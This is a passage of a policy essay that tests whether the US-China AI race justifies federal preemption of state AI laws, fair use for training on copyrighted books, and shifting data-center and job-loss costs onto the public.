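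In September, Senate negotiators went further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm) and let the government block unsafe models. Blocking a model could delay its developer by months, whereas a disclosure law might delay it by a few days. This one federal rule could therefore shrink America's lead in public models more than fifty milder state laws would.

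The administration also objected that state laws push an ideology on AI developers, a complaint that doesn't depend on China. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a July proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. The complaint is fair to debate, but settling it wouldn't show how far ahead of China the developers are.

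The proposals combine preemption with very different federal duties:

| Proposal | What happens to state laws | What developers must do instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Companies that join a federal partnership escape state rules on frontier model security | Nothing, since joining is voluntary |
| House moratorium, May 2025 | States can't regulate AI for ten years | Nothing new |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Congress overrides laws that "impose undue burdens" | Follow a national standard, with no new rulemaking body |
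| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | States can't target model development for three years | Address and disclose catastrophic risks |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Congress overrides state AI laws | Meet a duty of care, and face possible blocking of unsafe models |

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Unlike the company's 2025 submission, the bill included preemption. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would override state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but leave those on child safety and civil rights in place.

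Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, check the laboratories' models, and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. To block a model, the department would have to convince a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

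Critics mostly objected that the federal rule was too light. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out that evaluators wouldn't need a license, and he expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. If he is right, the bill would replace some state duties with a federal rule that protects the public less, and the convenience of a single rule is a poor reason to accept that.

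Anthropic said its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the draft turned ideas the company had been promoting for months into bill text, but didn't include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for. He seems right about this, because lawmakers negotiating over a text are likely to start from what it says, not what its author would have liked to add.

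A few weeks later, Dario Amodei asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation with required risk assessments, audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A speed limit could slow American laboratories far more than any state disclosure law, so an estimate of the delay relative to Chinese laboratories is even more necessary for his proposal than for the patchwork argument. As in his September essay, export controls are part of the mechanism.

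### One disclosure duty, four questions

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model. In that report, the largest developers must summarize how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. A company might argue that this duty will help China win.

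The duty applies when a company releases a model, so the lead at stake would be in public models. It doesn't limit how many chips a company can buy or stop the company from using an unreleased model in its own research.

The duty could shrink that lead if a company had to hold back a model because its report wasn't ready. But the law sets no waiting period and doesn't require the state's approval. Companies also wrote such reports before they had to. Anthropic's submission cites the "system card" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a document on the model's capabilities and risks that the company published in February 2025, the month it released the model. SB 53 can therefore delay a release only through the work it adds to this practice. Any delay from China's own approval process has to be subtracted from that delay to find the law's effect on the lead.

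Suppose the report takes ten people four weeks, at $10,000 per person per week, for a total of $400,000. If all fifty states demanded separate reports at the same cost, the total would be $20 million, less than 0.1% of a $25 billion training budget. If the work also delayed each release by a week, the gap between the best closed models and the best open one, which Raschka put at 93 days in December 2026, would fall to about 86 days. As with a 30-day wait, the loss wouldn't grow with each release.

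These figures are invented, and a company could replace them with better ones from its own records. It might show that its lawyers take six weeks to clear a report, or that Chinese developers still learn something useful from redacted reports. Either would be a substantive argument based on the race with China. But if someone had asked whether the company would publish its test results, it would still need to answer yes or no.

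### Children and chatbots

Laws that protect children are the hardest to connect to competition with China. California's SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

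A reminder every three hours doesn't slow the training of a model or use up chips. A company could argue that the law will lose it young users, and that it would have spent the revenue from them on research. But it would need to say how much revenue it expects to lose, and why the loss would hold back research rather than reduce profits. It would also have to compare the law with the rules Chinese companies face. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules under which chatbots with human-like personalities would remind users to take a break after two hours. If both countries require much the same thing, the law delays American companies hardly any more than their Chinese competitors.

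Anthropic's draft preemption proposal exempts state child-safety laws, and Trump's December 2025 order told his advisers to do the same when drafting legislation. The exemptions may simply be good politics after the Senate vote. They are still awkward for anyone who argues that fifty different sets of rules will make America lose its lead, since they would allow fifty different sets of child-safety rules. A defender could reply that child-safety rules govern products, while other state rules govern how companies build models. That distinction is sensible, and it means that a state law's content matters more to the contest with China than the number of states that have one.

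States can also act without a special AI law. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*. The attorneys general accuse OpenAI of breaking laws against unfair and deceptive business practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe while accelerating safety testing. Competition with China might help explain why a company hurried its tests, but it has no bearing on whether the company told its customers the truth about them.

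## Copyright and payment for training data

In its March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI cited competition with China as a reason to let American developers train on copyrighted work, such as books, under fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission or payment. It predicted that Chinese developers would train on whatever data they liked, including copyrighted data, and said that if American developers couldn't rely on fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". The passage appears in *OpenAI comment to White House Office of Science & Technology Policy*, a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows the copyright suits.

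### Why companies copy books and articles

A language model learns by predicting a missing word in a text, checking the prediction, and adjusting itself, billions or trillions of times. A developer has to copy a text to train on it, and most recent writing, including most web pages, is under copyright.

Books are especially useful as training data. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California explains that they are well written and keep a consistent style over a great length, which helps a model learn to handle more text at once. A Meta employee wrote that books were "definitely" the best source the team could think of. Even so, about two-thirds of the training data for Meta's first two Llama models came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free collection of web pages. Unlike many books, most web pages have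 no publisher to negotiate with.

### How fair use works

Congress told courts to weigh four factors together:

1. The purpose of the copying. It helps if the use is "transformative", meaning that it does something new instead of replacing the original. Making money from it counts somewhat against the copier.
2. The nature of the work. A novel gets stronger protection than a list of facts.
3. How much the copier took. Developers usually copy whole works, but judges also ask how much of each work the public ends up seeing.
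4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

The first and fourth factors usually decide the case. In June 2025, two federal judges in California applied them to AI training within two days of each other and disagreed about the fourth. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not. He thought authors had no more right to object to competition from AI than to competition from schoolchildren who learn to write well from their books.

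Chhabria said that analogy didn't fit, because one person with a model can produce countless books. He thought a flood of AI-written romance novels could reduce sales of human-written ones even if the model copied no sentences, an effect he called market dilution. Meta still won, because the thirteen authors who sued it offered no evidence of dilution.

None of the four factors asks whether a ruling would help a foreign country.

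### Three premises

OpenAI's claim rests on three premises: Chinese developers have free access to protected works, American developers would lose access without fair use, and that loss would decide the race. In 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made much the same argument, saying that China would train on all the data regardless and that America would lose without fair use.

Google was more careful. In its submission, it called winning the AI race important to national security but didn't explicitly link that to looser copyright rules, according to Axios' *Alden newspapers slam OpenAI's, Google's AI proposals* (2025). The Alden newspapers called both companies' proposals "self-serving", which may be true but doesn't show whether the premises are right.

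Chinese law doesn't give AI developers free access to copyrighted work. The 2023 measures on generative AI protect intellectual property and require developers to get training data from lawful sources. China's Copyright Law lists the uses that need no permission, and AI training isn't among them.

Chinese courts have been more flexible than the statute. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court held a company liable because its image service produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. It didn't order the company to delete training data, since the company was using another firm's model. Later that year, the Hangzhou Internet Court held a platform liable over an add-on model that a user had trained on Ultraman pictures. But it also suggested that judges should be fairly lenient about training and stricter about what models produce. This approach falls short of the "unfettered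 access" OpenAI described, though American developers would welcome it from their own courts.

OpenAI's premise is easier to defend as a claim about practice than as a claim about law. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so a writer may never learn that a Chinese company copied her book. American copyright law generally doesn't reach copying done in China, and suing there is hard for an American author. If Chinese developers use pirated books and nobody stops them, OpenAI is roughly right, whatever the statute says. But the only support OpenAI gave in the passage was that the Chinese government backs its critical industries.

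The second premise is the weakest. Chhabria writes that when a company loses on fair use, it often just has to buy a license, and must stop only if it is "unwilling or unable to pay".

The third premise depends on how much data American companies would lose. If they lost every copyrighted text, including most of the web, their models would probably be much worse, and more chips might not make up for it. If they lost only the books of authors who refused to sell, the damage would be far smaller, and America would still have about seven times as much AI compute as China. OpenAI didn't say which loss it meant or estimate the effect of either.

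OpenAI's passage does better on the four questions than most uses of the race framing. It names a one-sided mechanism, a rule that would bind American developers but not their Chinese rivals. It defines the lead only loosely, as one in frontier AI, and "effectively over" doesn't quantify the effect on that lead. The passage answers the government's question, because the government asked for policies and OpenAI asked for fair use. The argument is substantive, but its conclusion is exaggerated. The same words would be a deflection if an author had asked OpenAI whether it would pay her.

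### What payment would cost

Meta had planned to pay for books. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses, less than half a percent of the roughly $28 billion in capital spending the company reported in 2023. The talks went badly, with some publishers not replying and only one proposing a price. Authors, not publishers, usually held the rights to license books for AI training, and no organization licensed those rights collectively.

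In spring 2023, after the matter was escalated to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on books it had downloaded for free from LibGen, a pirate library. Meta had trouble finding sellers of book licenses, but it stopped looking after confirming that LibGen held most of what certain publishers could have licensed to it.

The best-known payment so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of the *Bartz* case, which Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports won approval in July 2026. It comes to about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The settlement compensates authors for past piracy, so it is a poor guide to the price of a license, which could be much lower.

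The suits against OpenAI are larger. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). At $3,000 each, that would be $32.4 billion. American law lets owners of registered works claim fixed damages, normally at least $750 per work, or $8.1 billion if every work qualified.

Scott Alexander's method for safety rules can convert these sums into time. The table assumes that a developer takes the whole payment out of a $25 billion training budget, and that America starts with ten times China's compute and a 93-day lead.

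| Payment | Share of the training budget | Time lost from a 93-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million, Meta's top figure for licenses | 0.4 percent | about 4 hours |
| $1.5 billion, Anthropic's settlement | 6 percent | 2.5 days |
| $8.1 billion, fixed damages at $750 a work | 32 percent | 16 days |
| $32.4 billion, the settlement's price for 10.8 million works | 130 percent | more than the budget can cover |

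If the developer paid $1.5 billion for every new model, the loss would stay at 2.5 days as long as its budget didn't shrink. A company might lose no time if it borrowed the money or accepted lower profits.

The potential damages in the bottom rows give the industry a better argument than license fees do. Damages for willful infringement can reach $150,000 a work, or $1.6 trillion for 10.8 million works. A court is unlikely to award that much, but the threat alone could scare off investors. That is a reason to limit damages for past copying, but Congress could do so without making future copying free.

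### When nobody can sell a license

The strongest case that copyright affects the contest concerns the number of rights to be licensed, much more than their price. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag points out that licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does for the songs that the royalty collector ASCAP handles, but he thinks it can't work for billions. The deals that make headlines cover a tiny part of what frontier models need, and he expects that no market will ever form for the trillions of words and word fragments in their training data.

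An anonymous forum post from 2009 might be worth a fraction of a cent to a developer, and finding its author would cost far more. If the law required permission for every such post, American developers would have to leave most of them out, however much money they had, while Chinese developers could keep using them. American models would be worse as a result, though nobody has publicly measured by how much. This argument addresses the second question better than anything in OpenAI's submission, because it explains why money wouldn't solve the problem.

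Chhabria finds it "hard to believe" that licensing markets won't develop. He expects that if companies had to buy licenses or go without books, publishers would collect the rights from their authors and sell them in bulk. His argument is convincing for books and newspapers, but much less so for the web pages that made up most of the early Llama data. Even for books, if publishers took a year to gather the rights and American developers could do nothing useful in the meantime, the delay would reduce their lead far more than the fees would.

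But Sag's argument supports guaranteed access, which needn't be free. Congress could let developers use any published text for a fee that the government sets, whether or not the owners agree. American musicians already record cover versions of songs on roughly those terms. Developers would keep access to the data, and authors would be paid something. Chinese companies might avoid the fee, but developers could bear a cost of the kind in the table more easily than the loss of training data.

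### The Justice Department's statement

On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department sided with OpenAI in the suits that the New York Times, the Authors Guild and others have brought in Manhattan. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* says this appears to be the government's first direct intervention in the AI training cases. The department set out its view in the *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), which has about four pages on the national interest and fifteen on copyright law.

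The department never names China, but it says that rules which make it "significantly more difficult" to build an AI industry give an advantage to "foreign adversaries who are not so encumbered". In footnote 13, it takes "no position" on whether licensing would be "financially or logistically feasible". It adds that even if paid licensing didn't threaten the industry's existence, it would "at least hamper innovation" and put American companies at a disadvantage against rivals in countries that don't consistently respect American intellectual property law.

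That claim is much weaker than OpenAI's prediction that the race would be over. The government had good reason to adopt the prediction if it thought a court would believe it. Instead it chose a claim that is nearly impossible to deny, since any cost that falls on only one side is a disadvantage. The department explains how the disadvantage would arise, but it doesn't say which lead is at stake or how much of it licensing would use up.

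Another footnote says that the government doesn't contend the copying was for its benefit under section 1498 of the judicial code. That law covers contractors who copy protected works for the government with its consent. The owner can't stop them but can sue the government for compensation. So Congress has already given owners a right to compensation when the nation's need for a work overrides their wish to withhold it.

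The department's other policy argument is about competition at home. It warns that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licenses, and that the fees would mostly go to "old mainstream media companies". This is hard to reconcile with the argument about foreign adversaries, because if the largest companies can pay, licensing won't do much to slow the laboratories that lead the contest with China. The burden would fall on startups, which is a good reason to worry about fees but a separate concern from losing that contest.

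The other arguments are ordinary copyright ones and don't depend on any view of China. The department says that training has a new purpose, that judges should consider it separately from what a model later writes, and that a competing text legally harms an author only if it resembles hers. It notes that the young Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and didn't owe him money whenever she published.

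Sag mostly agrees with the department but thinks it separates training from output too sharply. He says that if a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels kept producing near copies of them, that would be some evidence of why its developer had copied the books.

The New York Times argues that AI products substitute for its journalism and that the judge should follow the Supreme Court and the federal appeals court in New York instead of the recent California rulings, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

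In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a web page for the public, OpenAI defends fair use by pointing to medical research, small businesses and local newsrooms, and doesn't mention China. Companies can reasonably fit their arguments to their audience, but if losing fair use really would end the race, it is odd to leave that out of a long page on why fair use matters.

### Where a public benefit can count

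In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court said that judges weighing the fourth fair use factor can consider the public benefits of the copying, and may compare them with the money the copyright owner is likely to lose. The Court also asked whether those benefits relate to the creation of new expression, which copyright is meant to encourage.

Chhabria considered that question. He gave little weight to Llama's ability to help someone with their taxes, and more to its ability to help people write text or software. On balance, the public benefit slightly favored Meta. By the same reasoning, help with military planning would probably count for about as little as help with taxes. The Justice Department argues that creative benefits "often overlap with national security interests", because models can help officials draw inferences from facts in Times articles. But officials could draw the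 same inferences with a model whose developer had paid the Times.

A benefit counts for more when the copying itself produces it. In April 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, considered the case of a company that had copied technical standards after governments wrote them into law. According to the US Copyright Office's summary of *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc*, the court found a "clear and significant" benefit in making the law available. The court also recognized that the public could lose out if the copying discouraged the standards body from updating its work. A similar concern applies to the argument about China, since models also need new journalism to learn from and somebody has to pay for that journalism.

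National security is more clearly relevant once a judge has found infringement and must decide what to do about it. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose test courts also apply to copyright, the Supreme Court required judges to consider the public interest before ordering anyone to stop. A company could argue that withdrawing a model would harm the country's defenses and that the authors should get money instead. This argument would use the race framing substantively, because it would address the loss of access that OpenAI says it fears.

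### What judges have made of the argument

Meta told Chhabria that the "public interest" would be "badly disserved" if AI developers couldn't train on copyrighted text without paying. He took this to imply that adverse copyright rulings would stop the technology. He called that suggestion "ridiculous" in his introduction and later wrote that it "doesn't pass the straight face test". He noted that Meta expected its generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years.

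Chhabria's remark is popular with critics of the industry, but it covers less than they sometimes suppose. He was answering a claim that AI development would stop, and he conceded that companies might "move somewhat more slowly or make somewhat less money". People who make the race argument carefully predict that kind of slowdown. He answers the "effectively over" claim well but has no real answer to footnote 13.

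Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup that has since closed, pressed the security argument much harder. To compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database, Ross trained its search tool on about 25,000 memos. The memos' writers had used thousands of Westlaw headnotes, which are its editors' short summaries of legal points in court opinions. In February 2025, a trial judge ruled against Ross. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz reports that he had weighed the tool's possible public benefit against the harm to Westlaw's market.

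On appeal to the Third Circuit, Ross warned that the decision "risks ending the American lead in AI development", Law360 reported. In March 2026, Ross sent the judges a letter about Anthropic's new legal action against the Defense Department. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports that Ross argued in the letter that a finding of fair use was "paramount" to national security because the government "heavily relies on AI models" that need training data.

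The government's reliance on AI models doesn't show that it relies on anyone's freedom to copy Westlaw. Ross's best point was that its tool used the same basic technology as the frontier models, so a broad ruling against it could apply to OpenAI too. But the judges could avoid that by ruling narrowly. Ross could also have written its training questions from the court opinions themselves, which nobody owns.

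Nobody mentioned China or national security at the oral argument in June, according to the Third Circuit's *Transcript from the audio recording of the oral argument* (2026). The judges wanted to know what Ross's product did and whether it would replace Westlaw. Judge Emil Bove asked Ross's lawyer, Mark Davies, several times how it differed from Westlaw for a user, and complained of "a lot of dancing". Davies then admitted that "at some level, they're the same" and described some differences. A judge can keep asking until a lawyer answers, but a senator with five minutes usually can't. When Davies later said that startups have to raise money and move fast, Bove replied, "That sounds very commercial and you're talking about public policy."

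Ross tried again in September by sending the court the Justice Department's new statement, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *ROSS Intelligence informs Third Circuit of United States’ Statement of Interest* (2026). Thomson Reuters answered that the statement didn't support Ross's defense, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

On 29 September, the Third Circuit ruled against Ross. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote that Ross presented the case as being about the future of legal AI, but that it was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had copied Thomson Reuters' work to build a directly competing product with much the same purpose. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first American appellate ruling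 on whether AI training can be fair use.

The ruling may have little bearing on the OpenAI suits. Ross's tool only returned quotations from court opinions, and the judges stressed that their case didn't involve generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes. The ruling also doesn't bind courts in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein will decide the OpenAI suits. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that both sides have asked Stein to rule without a trial, and that on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders.

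If Stein rules for OpenAI, it may be hard to tell whether the rivalry with China helped. Sag would be surprised if a court cited national security as its reason for reading the statute one way, but not if judges considered it "below the surface". Stein could adopt the department's fifteen pages on copyright law without citing the other four pages.

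## Jobs, power bills and water: questions about who bears the cost

Authors who want payment for their books are asking who should bear a cost of building AI. Workers who may lose their jobs are asking much the same question, as are households worried about what nearby data centers will do to their power bills and water. Someone can believe that America must build AI as fast as possible and still think that a laid-off clerk should get help, or that a technology company should pay for its own power lines. The race with China may be a good reason to build, but it is relevant to who should pay only if that decision changes how much gets built, or how soon.

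American law already separates the question of whether a project is needed from the question of who bears its cost. When a government builds a highway, the public's need for the road lets it take a farmer's land, but it still has to pay her for it.

### One data center, two ways to pay

Suppose a company builds a one-gigawatt data center for $40 billion, and the local utility has to spend $1.2 billion on new lines and substations to supply it. If the utility recovers that money from its 500,000 households over 20 years, each household pays $120 a year, or $10 a month, before interest.

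| | Households pay for the upgrade | The company pays for the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to each household | $10 a month for 20 years | Nothing |
| Cost to the company | $40 billion | $41.2 billion |
| Computing power built | 1 gigawatt | 1 gigawatt |

The figures are invented, but they show why the race with China can't settle who should bear the cost. America gets the same chips in the same building whoever pays. If a resident asks why her bill went up by $10 and an official replies that America can't lose to China, he has explained at most why the data center exists.

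The company could object that it has only $40 billion, so spending on power lines would leave less for chips. The upgrade would then reduce its computing power by 3 percent. If every American developer lost that much, a 93-day lead would shrink by a little over a day, according to the method used above for copyright payments. The company could also threaten to cancel the project. Cancellation would matter more, but the company should then show that a 3 percent rise in costs would make the data center unprofitable.

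A better argument is that a dispute over the bill could delay construction, and a year's delay would leave the country without that computing power for a year. But this is a reason to settle the dispute quickly, and charging the company might settle it sooner. In a poll reported by E&E News, support for a local data center halved once the question included a $10 rise in monthly energy bills. At $25, 48 percent of the people who had first said they could support a project would oppose it. Someone who wants to beat China therefore has a reason to keep the cost of the upgrade off household bills.

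### Asked about jobs

There seem to be surprisingly few clear examples of officials responding to questions about layoffs by changing the subject to China. When officials avoided these questions in 2025 and 2026, they usually turned to a topic other than China.

On 20 May 2026, a reporter asked President Trump for his message to families who were scared by the rise of AI and worried that their children wouldn't have jobs. According to a transcript from Senate Democrats (2026), he replied that AI "has been amazing because right now we have more jobs". The New Republic's *Try to Make Any Sense of This Trump Answer* reports that he then moved on to the stock market and the war with Iran. This is a deflection, because parents can't judge from current employment what work their children will have in ten years.

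The New Republic also calls his employment claim untrue because the unemployment rate was lower in 1953 and 2023. But his claim was about the total number of people in work, which can reach a record in a growing population even as the unemployment rate rises.

Trump had used the same statistic a few months earlier, when Tom Llamas of NBC told him that AI had already started to take jobs. "That kills that question," he added, according to the Tampa Free Press' *Trump Claps Back At NBC News Host*. The statistic appears to be accurate, with about 164 million Americans employed that December, but an economy can add jobs overall while AI eliminates some. When Llamas raised people's fears again, Trump gave more of an answer. He said people had said the same about the internet and robots, and "you end up, if you're smart, doing great." He didn't say what should happen to people who don't adapt.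 He didn't bring up China in either reported exchange.

Trump did mention both jobs and China on 4 May, at a White House event for small businesses. Washington Examiner's *Trump says AI will probably kill jobs* (2026) reports that he conceded AI would affect employment and also said, "We're leading China in AI." But he made the remark about China while opening the event, not in reply to anyone.

David Sacks came closest to answering concerns about jobs by turning to China. According to KION, a California television station, he told an audience that students and workers would need some retraining and that he didn't want to minimize this. KION then reported that AI "nevertheless remains a national security priority" and that Sacks thought China was only three to six months behind. Because "nevertheless" is the reporter's word, it is unclear whether Sacks used the rivalry to end the discussion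 of retraining or simply moved to the next point in his talk.

Careless quotation could easily make someone seem to dodge a question about jobs. In Axios' *Alex Karp unplugged* (2025), the chief executive of the software company Palantir says that AI will help people with vocational training "make a lot more money", and that either America or China will be "the dominant player". Axios presents these as separate points from a long interview, but they sound like an evasion when quoted side by side. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June 2026 that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). The article's opening doesn't include the question he was asked, so it doesn't show whether he was directly answering a question about the biggest risks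 or avoiding one about layoffs.

Some officials did address jobs directly. Sacks told the Amazon Web Services Summit in Washington that he didn't expect "a giant wave of unemployment", because earlier technologies had made workers more productive, according to HCAMag's *White House AI czar downplays AI’s impact on employment*. *White House Says AI Has Not Yet Taken Jobs* (Lee, 2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told CNBC in May 2026 that there was "no sign in the current data" of anyone losing a job to AI. Hassett's claim can be checked and doesn't depend on China, but it leaves out graduates who are never hired in the first place. In November 2025, he had told CNBC that AI was creating a "quiet time" in the labor market by reducing the need for entry-level workers.

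Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese AI entrepreneur who once ran Google's business in China, made the most complete proposal on compensation, because he said both who should pay and who should receive the money. In December 2026 he said that 40 percent was "a very conservative estimate" of the jobs AI would replace, though his forecast may be far too high. Wilkins (2026), in *Chinese Boss Says AI Will Replace Over 40 Percent of All Jobs*, reports that Lee proposed taxing AI laboratories to support and retrain displaced workers. Lee admitted that poor countries would have no "AI tycoons" to tax.

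An American executive could make a substantive argument against that tax, since it might fall on her company and not on its Chinese rivals. If it took 5 percent of every American developer's training budget, it would shorten a 93-day lead by about two days, by the same method as before. Opposing the tax because of that two-day loss would be a proper use of the race framing, though it might not persuade many laid-off workers.

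### Proposals for workers

A rule that makes employers report layoffs would cost far less. Federal law already requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of many mass layoffs, and a new rule could require them to say whether AI was one of the reasons. For now, the public has to rely on what employers choose to announce. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted more than 50,000 American job cuts in 2025 for which employers cited AI. That number leaves out cuts where employers didn't disclose AI's role, and it may include some that employers blamed on AI but would have made anyway.

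Answering one more question on a form uses no chips, and banks, retailers and other ordinary employers would do most of the work, so it seems unlikely to measurably reduce the lead in models or computing power. It also wouldn't pay anyone, so workers' requests for compensation would still need an answer.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger measure, an "AI Sovereign Wealth Fund" that would take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and eventually pass the returns to the public, according to Fortune (2026). Giving up shares wouldn't take cash out of this year's training budget, but investors would own less of each company and might invest less as a result. Chinese companies wouldn't face the same loss. The effect would depend on the size of the stake. Opponents could fairly cite the race with China if they estimated the lost investment rather than only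 saying that the fund would help China.

Slowing the replacement of workers would affect the race more directly, because it would slow the adoption of AI. But faster adoption isn't always better for a country. PBS News' *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026) reports that AI is beginning to reshape China's job market with the support of state policies, and that some economists think those policies could weaken the whole economy. If they are right, protecting workers might set America back less than the idea of a simple race implies.

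### What residents ask about data centers

Higher electricity bills are voters' most common worry about data centers. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) cites an OpenAI-funded national survey from October 2026 in which 23 percent of voters named bills as their main concern, 15 percent named harm from AI, 15 percent strain on the grid, and 13 percent water use. In Texas, 76 percent of voters expected a new local data center to raise their bill.

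Power bills have gone up. About 80 percent of people who have lived in the same home for three years say their bill has risen, and one American in five reports cutting back on groceries to pay it. But these surveys measure what people pay and fear, so they can't show how much of the increase data centers caused. Fuel prices, storm damage and the replacement of old equipment also raise bills.

A data center can raise its neighbors' bills through the cost of a grid upgrade, as in the example above, or through the price of power itself. In parts of the country, grid operators hold capacity auctions, which pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. If expected demand grows faster than supply, the auction price rises and utilities pass the increase on to all their customers. A company that pays for all its own lines can therefore still make its neighbors' power more expensive.

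A data center can reduce that second effect by bringing new supply with it. In the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), the attorney Michael Rosen mentions Microsoft's work to reopen a nuclear plant at Three Mile Island and OpenAI's billion-dollar alliance with SB Energy. A large customer can even lower other people's bills if local rates make it pay enough toward the fixed costs of the existing grid. When a resident asks what a data center will do to her bill, a developer can therefore give her an estimate in dollars without mentioning any other country.

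The same is true of water. Evaporative cooling can use a lot of water, while closed systems use much less but may need more electricity. Residents need to know how much water the data center will take in a dry summer, and from where. If saving water makes the computing more expensive, the race with China becomes relevant, but as with the power lines, the developer would have to show that the extra cost means fewer chips.

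Tax breaks are the hardest of the local costs to defend by pointing to China, because states often offer them to win a project from another state. If Oregon refuses and the company builds in Idaho instead, the United States gets the same amount of computing power. Competition with China is a reason for a tax break only if the company would otherwise build abroad, build later or not build at all. Nearly 75 percent of Oregon voters oppose tax breaks for data centers, according to a poll that VanderHart (2026) reported for Oregon Public Broadcasting.

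### Answering with China, or with money

*The Real "AI Race" Isn't With China* (2026), an essay by Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that opposes data centers, criticizes how the industry responds to questions about water and electricity prices. It warns that if every such question "can be dismissed or lessened" as helping China, meaningful debate will end. The worry is reasonable, but the essay doesn't quote a developer or official who gave a resident that reply. As with jobs, the documented replies are more varied than the essay suggests.

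Trump's own argument to communities is mostly about money. TechRadar reports that he accused places that block data centers of choosing poverty over buildings that generate "tremendous amounts of money". On 21 October 2026, he suggested that companies pay a "dividend" to the community or the people in it. Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) traces the idea to the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that modeled it on the checks Alaska sends its residents from oil and mineral revenue.

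The dividend does answer the question of who should pay. It also costs little compared with the data center. If a developer gave $10,000 to each of 5,000 nearby households, the total would be $50 million, or 0.125 percent of a $40 billion project.

But many people don't want the money. In October, the news site's polling arm, Heatmap Pro, asked 2,500 registered voters how large a one-time payment they would accept in return for a data center near them. A majority said no amount would be enough. Among those who named a price, the median was about $10,000, but the average was $146,000 because some people entered $999,999, the highest figure the survey allowed. The survey's offer was hypothetical, and people might respond differently to a real one. But when the developer NorthPoint proposed paying residents of Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, $10,000 each, they compared it to a bribe.

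Part of the anger may be about who gets to decide. In the survey OpenAI paid for, 28 percent of voters said politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23 percent who cited the data centers themselves. An official who answers objections by pointing to the race with China could easily make that complaint worse, even if he is right about it.

### How far the opposition has spread

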